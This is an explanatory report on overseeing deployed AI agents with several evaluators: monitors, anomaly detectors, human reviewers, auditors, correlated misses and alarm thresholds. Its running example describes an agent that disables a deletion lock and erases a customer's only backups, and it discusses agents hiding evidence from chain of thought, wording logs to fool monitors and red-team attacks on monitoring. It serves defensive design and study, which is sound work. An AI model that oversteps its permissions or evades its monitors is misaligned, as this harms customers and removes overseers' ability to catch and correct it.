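# Overseeing deployed AI with several independent evaluators: design, evidence and the risk of capture

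## What layered oversight of a deployed AI system consists of

In layered oversight, several evaluators watch an AI system while customers use it, so that one can catch a failure another has missed. An evaluator is any person, program or organisation that judges the system's behaviour. Software does most of the watching, because no staff could review everything a popular system does. People check the small part the software flags, and an outside body may periodically inspect the whole arrangement. The developer, the company that builds the system, usually runs everything except the outside inspection.

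The need for oversight grew when AI systems went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An AI agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages on a customer's behalf, and some of those actions are irreversible. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (roughly, actions that no human intended) to all tool-using work in the external deployment, at "significant compute cost".

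From here on, this report uses one invented example with fixed figures. A developer sells businesses an agent that carries out 10 million tasks a month. Ten of those tasks end in a serious failure, meaning one bad enough that missing even a single case matters. The rest are harmless, though the agent does many of them clumsily.

### One task and its overseers

A customer asks the agent to free up space in a cloud storage account. The agent finds a large folder that looks unused but is locked against deletion. It switches off the lock and deletes the folder, which held the customer's only backups.

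While the agent works, logging software records the request, the text in which the model reasons before it acts (its chain of thought), every command and every reply. All later oversight depends on this record. An evaluator who sees only the agent's closing message, which says it has freed 400 gigabytes, has no evidence to check that claim against. Even a full record can contain little useful evidence, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its chain of thought.

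A monitor then reads the record. Monitors are automated evaluators, often language models, that flag suspicious records of what a deployed system did. Here the disabled lock should raise the monitor's score. An anomaly detector also scores the record, but it compares the record with normal behaviour rather than with a description of a bad deletion. It flags this task because agents rarely delete so much at once in an account like this one. This method can catch kinds of failure that nobody foresaw, but it also flags a lot of behaviour that is merely unusual.

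A human reviewer opens the flagged record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful human monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. In the case of the deleted backups, the log must contain the command that switched off the lock, and the reviewer must spot it among several hundred other lines and know what such a lock is for.

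The reviewer may well lack the power to suspend the agent. Escalation means passing a flagged case to someone with the authority to act, and it can fail even when every earlier step has worked. Gaube and colleagues require that the person receiving the case has the permission, skill and willingness to step in, and that a workable intervention exists at that moment. They tried their planning template on an AI hiring system and, by writing down who held which role, found a risk that the division of responsibility between the two official overseers would be unclear.

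Someone also has to look at more than one case at a time. Restoring this customer's files is what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight if it happens soon enough to prevent harm. Engineers are doing systemic oversight when they notice that the agent has switched off forty locks this month and retrain it. A compliance officer works at another level, holding the developer to its contracts and to the law. Each level can alert the others to problems.

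Last, an outside organisation checks the chain without rereading 10 million records. It may try to get bad behaviour past the monitors, as METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, has done at two developers. METR's *Updates* list a three-week attack by a staff member on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which an employee of the research group Redwood Research took part. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They tested the monitoring of agents that the developers use in-house, though OpenAI describes its customer-facing monitoring as parallel to its internal monitoring.

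### The numbers

The base rate is the share of all cases that are serious failures, here ten in 10 million, or one in a million. The catch rate is the share of serious failures that an evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, both of which sound respectable. A month then looks like this:

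| | Serious failures | Harmless tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 10,000 | 10,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

About one flag in 1,250 is real. At five minutes a flag, review takes about 830 hours a month, or the work of five people. Each reviewer reads about 2,000 records a month and sees one or two serious failures. If the reviewers recognise six of the eight failures that reach them, they and the monitor together catch 60% of the ten failures, and every further step that can go wrong lowers that rate. Adding an anomaly detector that flags five of the ten would bring the total flagged to between eight and ten, depending on how many of the monitor's two misses it catches.

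In a real deployment, nobody knows the true number of serious failures, which the example set at ten. In its account of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of misbehaviours, which it judged to be aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single stretch of model output and a task can take many, so the comparison is loose, but 0.01% of 10 million would be 1,000 cases, a hundred times the number of serious failures in the example. The reported figure also counts only the cases that monitoring found, and a developer can't tell from flags alone what share of all cases that is. If monitoring catches 80% of cases, the true number is a quarter higher than the count; if it catches 10%, the true number is ten times the count.

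### Arrangements that are easy to confuse

Oversight is redundant when several evaluators check the same behaviour, so that one can catch what another misses. The monitor and the anomaly detector are redundant because both score every record. Oversight is federated when the evaluators belong to different organisations, none of which controls the others. A developer that runs five monitors of its own has redundancy without federation. Oversight can also be federated but not redundant, for example if one outside body tests only for help with biological weapons and another only for hacking.

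A recent agreement shows how oversight can have several layers but lack redundancy. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) lists its terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: companies should have internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. Only the controls monitor individual tasks. If they miss the deleted backups, nobody in the higher layers is reading the record of that task. The higher layers can keep the controls working, which matters a great deal, but they don't provide a second chance to catch an individual failure.

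Testing before release and monitoring afterwards can reveal different things. If an agent fails seriously in one of every million ordinary tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing a serious failure. Testers therefore try to provoke failures, which shows what the system can be made to do but gives little evidence of how often it will do it unprompted. The tested version may also differ from the released one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify the final configuration of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Monitoring after release covers the real system on real tasks, but it detects a failure only once it is under way or over.

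How much that matters depends on whether the check holds the action. In a holding check, the command to delete the folder waits until a monitor or a person approves it. In review after the fact, the agent acts and the evaluators read the record later, which is too late to save this customer's backups but perhaps in time to protect the next customer's. Holding everything for human approval is impractical, because at one minute a task, 10 million tasks would occupy about a thousand full-time staff for a month. Holding only what the monitor flags would delay one task in a thousand, nearly always unnecessarily, and would require the monitor to finish reading before the agent acts. A developer can reasonably hold the few irreversible kinds of action and review the rest afterwards.

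### Who the evaluators are in late 2026

The developer pays its own teams, and they can see the most, including the model itself and every record they choose to keep. They also build and run the monitors, so they do most of the oversight described so far.

Non-profit evaluators see what developers agree to show them, and developers have recently shown them a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to non-public information on how they monitor AI in-house. Each company could make redactions, and could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR is funded mostly by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access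 from them.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models before release as far as developers allow. Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft of his executive order (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). During that month, the government would reportedly keep the models in high-security environments and log all access in detail (Fortune, 2026). None of these arrangements lets an institute see the 10 million tasks.

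Specialist contractors examine a model's behaviour in one field, often with tests they design themselves, and are commonly paid by the developer. In computer security, for example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94%. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Irregular has also worked on Anthropic's evaluations, so the same firm has tested models from two competing developers.

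Audit firms see the controls, documents and test results that fall within an agreed scope, and the company under audit normally pays. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no date for finishing the audits, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such audits, criticised this gap in *Schellman CEO*. Desai welcomed a new offering from the American accountants' institute and the certifier AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. In the example, the system would handle 30 million tasks and have 30 serious failures between tests.

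Outsiders given access by a developer do more varied work than the word "assessment" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, sorts this work into three functions in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

- In **confirmation**, the outsider checks the developer's own assessment by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or following the argument from results to conclusion. Rerunning takes a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, while the other two can be done largely from documents. An assessor working from documents alone sees the system as designed and can miss faults in how it runs.
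- In **robustness** work, the outsider brings methods of its own, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. This takes much more hands-on access, sometimes to a version of the model with limited safety training.
- In **supplementation**, the outsider lends expertise or extra hands to the developer's internal assessment.

Confirming the monitor's 80% catch rate means asking how the developer arrived at the figure and repeating the measurement. Testing its robustness means inventing new failures and counting how many the monitor misses. Supplementation means helping the developer build its test, which is useful but adds no independent judgement of the result. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, has an interest in saying that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, but the claim is true for a deployed system because none of the three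 functions involves an outsider reading live records month after month.

### Three questions to ask of any such system

Having six evaluators is reassuring only if the tasks that fool one of them do not fool the rest. Six monitors built on the same language model and reading the same incomplete log may all miss the same failures. Organisational ties between evaluators are also worth checking. For example, METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders.

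The 80% catch rate in the example is an assumption. A real developer has to measure the rate for the whole chain by planting known failures among real tasks and counting how many lead someone with authority to act. Counting only the flags its monitors raised does not measure this.

The organisations that evaluators depend on can punish them for bad news. An employer can sideline a reviewer, a client can change auditors, and a developer can refuse a non-profit or a government institute access the next time. The pressure need not be financial. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of its 2026 pilot, including the silent exit, and how readily it contested the companies' redactions.

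## Choosing evaluators that do not fail together

A second evaluator helps only by catching failures that the first one misses. In the running example, the monitor misses two serious failures a month. A second monitor with the same 80% catch rate could miss the same two. How likely that is depends on what the monitors have in common, which the developer can partly choose.

### The arithmetic of a shared miss

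An evaluator's miss rate, p, is the share of serious failures it fails to flag. For the monitor, p is 20%. If two such monitors miss independently, the chance that both miss a serious failure is p², or 4%. If they always miss the same failures, the chance stays at 20%, because the second monitor catches nothing the first one missed.

Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. To measure where, give each evaluator a variable that equals 1 when it misses a failure and 0 when it flags it. The covariance of the two variables is the chance that both miss, minus p². Each variable has variance p(1−p), and dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation r. Rearranging gives:

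P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

If two evaluators each miss 10% of failures (p = 0.10) and their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.44, close to what researchers have measured for language models, both miss about 5% of failures. When one evaluator misses a failure, the other then misses it about half the time, instead of one time in ten.

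When the miss rates p₁ and p₂ differ, the product p₁p₂ replaces p², and the square root of p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂) replaces p(1−p). The anomaly detector in the example misses 50% of failures, so the share missed by both it and the monitor is 10% + r × 20%. The detector catches nothing that the monitor missed at r = 0.5, while the pair catches every failure at r = −0.5. Correlation can be negative because an evaluator can be good at exactly the cases its partner misses, and the pair then misses fewer failures than it would if the evaluators' misses were independent.

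For a panel of n evaluators with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number of evaluators is:

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

The effective number is how many independent evaluators would give an average verdict as steady as the panel's. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no panel is equivalent to more than two independent evaluators. The effective number describes how well averaging or voting smooths out errors. When a single flag is enough to start a review, the chance that every evaluator misses the same failure matters more, and a developer has to count those shared misses separately.

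### Measurements on panels of language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these quantities for nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, from seven developers. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. On the main dataset, each model read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

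Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of the main dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent models with the same error rates. On the other two datasets, the nine models were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent ones, and the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote.

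Better ways of combining the answers closed little of that gap. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating each one's pattern of mistakes, and the best stable result closed 11% of the gap. Weighting by the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Unanimity was also weak evidence, since the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine models agreed.

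Judging sentence pairs is very different from finding a deleted backup in an agent's log. Some of the overlap may come from the labels, because 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong were in the third on which people disagreed most, so the "right" answer was sometimes a narrow preference. By contrast, nobody would dispute that the agent deleted the customer's only backups. But contested labels can't explain all of the overlap, because Kohli still found a correlation of 0.44 on a further test with settled answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

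The rarity of serious failures is a bigger obstacle. Kohli's correlation covers errors of every kind, but all except ten of the 10 million tasks in the example are harmless. A correlation computed over all of them would reflect shared false alarms and almost no shared misses. The developer needs r among serious failures only, and ten a month are too few to estimate it, so most of the data will have to come from planted failures. The true value could also be higher than Kohli's, because an agent that words its record to look harmless could mislead every monitor that reads it. A correlation near 0.4 is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption, but a much better one than zero.

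In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found similar values on a different task. At Amazon, they had language models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". They gave seven models from seven developers three prompts each, which made 21 judges, and ran them on 12,726 products. The average correlation was 0.36, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

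Scarinci and colleagues included each model three times, so they could compare errors within and across models. The errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.53 when both were the same model under different prompts and 0.34 when they were models from different developers. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time on average when they used three different models and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts.

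Their full panel scored 95.2% and its best member 92.1%, whereas Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member. The answer key may inflate the panel's score, since for 88.9% of the products the researchers accepted a label because the panel agreed with it. An expert who checked 400 of those labels rejected 3%.

The following table applies the measured correlations to two monitors that each miss 20% of the example's 120 serious failures a year. The calculation assumes that misses correlate as strongly as errors did in these experiments.

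| Pair of monitors | Correlation | Failures both miss in a year | Most that any panel of this kind is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5 | no limit |
| Different developers' models (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.34 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Same model, different prompts (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.53 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Identical | 1 | 24 | 1 |

Taking the extra monitor from another developer prevents about four more failures a year than prompting the same model differently. That is worthwhile, but it closes less than half of the gap to independence. Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, two models from one developer were only slightly more alike in their errors than two from different developers (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

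### Separate teams, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority output. Its reliability calculations assume that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

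Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repeat. This result answers part of the doubt about Kohli's panel, whose members were wrong about a third of the time, because the programs' failures coincided about ten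 times as often as independence would predict even though they failed on fewer than one test in a thousand on average.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers once the computer rounds them. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so common teaching was not the cause. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggested that testing removes faults unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. A developer that tunes all its monitors on the same list of past incidents is likely to see the same effect.

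Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small application, and that their result did not make redundancy useless. It meant that calculations that assume independence overstate reliability. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents came from five vendors and wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three languages. Groups of programs were, on average, more reliable than single ones, but programs still failed on the same inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports 426 inputs with joint failures in Pascal and 424 in Rust, where independence predicts 6 in each language, and 424 in Python, where it predicts 57.

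Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller in 1989, formalized the idea that some failures are harder to catch than others. Each failure has a difficulty h, the chance that a randomly picked evaluator misses it, and the average of h is the miss rate p. Two evaluators picked independently both miss that failure with chance h², which averages p² plus the variance of h across failures. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes shared misses more frequent than p², even between evaluators that have nothing in common.

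Suppose that eight of the example's ten monthly failures are easy to catch, and each monitor has a 5% chance of missing each one. The other two are hard, with an 80% chance of a miss. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still 20%, but two monitors now both miss an average of 1.3 failures a month, compared with 0.4 if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller let the pattern of difficulty differ between methods, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when failures that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, which makes shared misses rarer than under independence. This is the best theoretical reason to mix methods as well as models.

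### The floor under a panel of similar evaluators

Shared parts also cause evaluators to miss the same problems. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems and their auditors.

Suppose that, with chance γ, something defeats every evaluator of a given kind at once. It might be a log that omits a command, or a phrase that misleads one family of models. The rest of the time, each evaluator misses independently with chance q. The chance that k evaluators all miss is then:

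γ + (1−γ)·qᵏ

Adding evaluators shrinks qᵏ towards zero but does nothing to γ, which is the floor.

If half of the monitor's 20% miss rate comes from common causes, γ is 10%, q is about 11%, and the correlation between two monitors is 0.44. One monitor misses 2.0 of the ten monthly failures, two miss 1.11, three miss 1.01, and a hundred would still miss 1.00. One monitor paired with the anomaly detector also misses 1.0, even though the detector catches only half of all failures, provided that the detector is immune to whatever defeats the monitors and otherwise misses independently of them. Adding one mediocre evaluator that fails for different reasons therefore helps as much as adding an unlimited number of good monitors of the same kind. Two monitors and the detector together miss 0.56. Adding a different kind of evaluator also produces more false alarms, because it flags different harmless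 tasks.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimated the floor by putting Kohli's result, rounded to two effective votes, into this model with a miss rate of 10%. They got a beta factor of 0.46 and a floor of 4.6%. For comparison, they cite IEC 61508, an engineering safety standard under which programmable electronics of differing designs should have a beta factor between about 0.005 and 0.05.

Taiko Toeda reran the calculations and pointed out that the 4.6% is only an upper bound. The same miss rate and correlation also fit a model in which difficulty varies smoothly and there is no floor. Both models predict that two evaluators will jointly miss about 4.9% of failures. For three evaluators, the model with a floor predicts 4.65% and the model without one predicts 3.20%. For nine, they predict 4.64% and 0.94%. Data on pairs of evaluators can't settle which model is right, so a developer has to run at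 least three evaluators on the same planted failures and count how many of the failures all of them miss.

When every evaluator reads the same log, the chance that they all fail together cannot fall below some minimum. If the logging software never recorded the command that switched off a lock, no evaluator can find it there.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an AI audit needs three separate grades of independence, each from 0 to 3: who controls the evaluator, which components it shares with the system it judges, and how well its evidence resists tampering. Auditors' professional codes instead treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks, and define it by money and relationships.

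| Grade | Owner | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but common tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
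| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No common learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from sealed hardware that vouches for the code it runs, so that invented entries show |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of them. A regulator-appointed auditor who runs the developer's own model on the agent's own reports still gets a 0. If a vendor won't disclose what its model is made from, the grade for components can't exceed 1.

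In the example, a separate team at the developer runs the monitor (1) on the developer's own logs (1). If the monitor uses the same model, prompts and tools as the agent, its components score 0, and so does the arrangement as a whole. Switching to another vendor's model and tools would raise the components to 2 and the overall grade to 1. After that, a better model would not raise the grade, because ownership and logs would still score 1.

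Ghanem and Al-Bander also attach detection percentages to the grades, but they calculated these from assumptions rather than measuring them. The best known is 5.9%, the share of the agent's missed faults that an ordinary internal audit would surface, among the kinds of fault the audit can see. This figure follows from their assumptions that 90% of the faults missed by an auditor from the same model family are common-cause misses and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody has yet planted these faults in a real agent and counted how many an audit surfaces.

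The lowest-grade rule also has a weakness, because a 2 for ownership is not equivalent to a 2 for evidence. In the paper's model, an internal team graded 1 for ownership but 3, the top mark, for components and evidence outperforms an arrangement graded 2 on all three, even though the team's overall grade is lower. Anyone who uses the scheme should publish all three grades.

The evidence grade also does not measure completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web addresses in which 74 readings were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the size limit of the program that took them. A digital fingerprint of such a reading can be genuine even though it covers only the beginning of the page. An agent's log that stops before the lock command would have the same defect, so they want every important record to specify what it covers and leaves out.

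### What a new evaluator must be able to tell apart

A correlation shows how often evaluators fail together, but not which evaluator to add. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a criterion for choosing one. Every evaluator sorts cases into groups whose members look identical to it, and it must give the same verdict on every case in a group. A new evaluator increases what a panel can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of cases that none of the existing evaluators can tell apart.

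An agent that reports freeing 400 gigabytes may have deleted old temporary files, or it may have switched off a lock and deleted the backups. An evaluator that reads only the agent's closing message can't tell which it did, and neither can ten such evaluators from ten vendors. A three-line script can tell the two cases apart by searching the agent's commands for a disabled lock.

Mahran extends the argument to an agent that controls one of the sources its evaluators read, such as its written reasoning. If the evaluators check the sources against one another, the agent can use the one it controls to hide only what none of the others would reveal. Records that the agent can't write, such as the storage company's own list of deletions, are therefore particularly valuable.

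The criterion is purely logical and does not include probabilities. An evaluator must tell two cases apart to judge both correctly, but that is not enough, since it may detect the disabled lock and still rate it harmless. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so a near-copy of an existing monitor can still help a little by averaging out chance errors. Within those limits, the criterion suggests an inexpensive test before buying an evaluator. A buyer can prepare pairs of records that differ only in the detail that matters and check whether the candidate scores them differently where the present evaluators do not.

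Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work at a coarser level, asking under what conditions whole methods fail. They begin with ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai check seven techniques for training safe AI systems against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the most practical techniques, in which a model learns from human ratings, another model's ratings or a supervisor weaker than itself, share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if the model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process that the three share.

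Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a deceptive model might fool it. Both can fail if training carries over badly to new situations.

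Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument, without measurements, and leaves monitoring out. It may still help to explain why models from rival developers make similar mistakes, as most of them go through much the same kind of training. The method of comparison is also easy to borrow. For the running example, a developer's first attempt might look like this:

| Condition | Language-model monitor | Monitor from another family | Anomaly detector | Fixed rule for disabled locks |
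|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record contains a persuasive excuse | Likely to fail | May fail | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The deletion resembles routine work | May fail | May fail | Likely to fail | Unaffected |
| Nobody foresaw this kind of failure | May fail | May fail | May catch it | Fails |
| The log omits the command | Fails | Fails | Likely to fail | Fails |

The entries are untested guesses, but the bottom row shows that a fifth evaluator reading the same log would add little.

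### What to vary

Before adding an evaluator, a developer can go through the following list. The items are ordered by a judgement of how much each would improve most arrangements.

1. Evidence read. Give at least one evaluator a source that the agent can't write to and that reaches it by a separate route. In the example, the storage company's deletion records would serve. If every evaluator depends on one log, fix that before buying another model.
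2. Method. Combine learned evaluators with fixed rules. No excuse in the record can persuade a rule that flags every disabled lock, but the rule finds nothing else. Someone other than the person who configured the agent should write it, or both may contain the same misunderstanding.
3. Model family. Choose a monitor from a different family than the agent's, and spend money on a further family before spending it on further prompts. Assume a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 until tests on planted failures give a better figure.
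4. Training data. Ask what each model learned from, including whether it learned from another model's output, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign of overlap. Monitors that the developer trains itself should not all learn from the same collection of past incidents.
5. Employer. Have someone outside the developer's chain of command run at least one evaluator. This does little for what a monitor can detect, but it can decide whether anyone hears about it. Check who else the outsider works for as well, since a contractor that several developers share can bring the same blind spot to all of them.

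## Setting anomaly detectors and alarms for rare failures

Most automated evaluators give each record a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The threshold determines how many serious failures and harmless tasks an evaluator flags, but it doesn't change how well the scores separate the two. When only one task in a million is a serious failure, even a threshold that looks strict can flag more harmless tasks than reviewers can check.

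### How detectors compute a score

A drift test compares a recent group of tasks with an earlier one. The developer picks something measurable about the inputs or outputs, such as request length or the number of locks the agent disables, and records its distribution over a reference period. The test measures how far the latest period departs from that distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest vertical gap between the two periods' cumulative curves. Counts are simpler to test. If the agent normally disables 20 locks a month, chance alone moves the count by about √20, or 4.5, so a month with 40 is more than four standard deviations too high. Engineers then know that something has changed, but not which task went wrong. Drift tests can also miss rare failures, since ten failures among 10 million tasks are too few to shift most distributions.

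Some input checks do work on individual cases. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes one for an AI system that inspects welds at a Renault plant. The check raises an alarm when a photograph is too dark, too bright or blurred. On 11,000 images, it caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the defect, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. But the check covers only image quality, so it raises no alarm when the AI system misreads a clear photograph of a bad weld.

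Distance scores start from an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar records close together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record x lies from the average μ of the reference records, allowing for how much normal records vary in each direction (their covariance, Σ):

D = √((x−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x−μ))

When each record is a single number instead of a list, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If tasks in accounts like the customer's delete 5 gigabytes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the 400-gigabyte deletion is almost 20 standard deviations above the average. Density methods such as the local outlier factor instead compare the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours, which helps when normal behaviour forms several clusters. But an embedding represents several hundred lines as one point, and a single command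 that disables a lock may barely move that point.

Probes read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of one). The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

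A developer needs labelled examples of harm to train a probe, but only harmless examples to build a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between activations. Either way, the detector can find only what the model represents. If the agent mistakes the backups for rubbish, its activations may contain no trace of the mistake. The detector is also tied to one version of the model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, so the developer has to test it again after every update.

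A language-model monitor reads a written policy and then the record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. Its policy has more than twenty rules for what to block, as well as exceptions and a definition of which systems count as the user's own. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It could make the same mistake when a customer asks an agent to free up space, because that request gives only vague consent.

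Probes and policy monitors are designed to find failures that somebody has labelled or described, while drift tests and distance scores flag anything unusual, harmful or not. They could flag a customer who deletes 400 gigabytes because they are moving an archive to another provider. If one task in a thousand is unusual for an innocent reason, a detector that flags every failure will still raise 10,000 false alarms in a month of 10 million tasks.

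### Base rates and second stages

Suppose the developer improves the example's monitor from a catch rate of 80% to 90% and keeps its false-alarm rate at 0.1%. The monitor now flags nine of the ten monthly failures, among about 10,000 harmless tasks. With base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is:

bc / (bc + (1−b)f)

When b is tiny, this is roughly bc/f. Increasing c from 90% to 100% raises the share by only a ninth, while cutting f to a tenth makes it about ten times as large. Figures from ordinary software monitoring therefore don't carry over. *Health Assurance* (2023) reports that, on average, 60% of the anomaly alarms were right on a platform monitoring more than 250 business models. To match that while catching nine failures, the monitor in the example could raise only six false alarms in 10 million tasks.

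The usual way to cut false alarms is to add a second stage, in which a slower, more careful monitor rereads only what the first one flagged. If the second monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 8.1 of the nine failures and 100 of the 10,000 harmless tasks. Review time falls from about 830 hours a month to nine, but the overall catch rate falls from 90% to 81%.

That calculation assumes the stages make unrelated errors. The next table applies the correlation formula from the previous section to both their misses and false alarms.

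| Correlation between the stages | Failures flagged by both | Harmless tasks flagged by both | Review hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 3,200 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 9,500 | 800 |

Shared misses do no harm here, because both stages must flag a failure for it to reach review, and a second stage that agrees with the first discards fewer of the failures the first one caught. But a correlation of only 0.1 between the stages' false alarms does serious harm, leaving 32 times as many harmless tasks to review as there would be if the false alarms were independent. A developer should therefore measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on tasks that the first stage flagged, since the rate on ordinary tasks will be far too low.

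Anthropic's coding monitor has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no output. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same input again and reasons before deciding.

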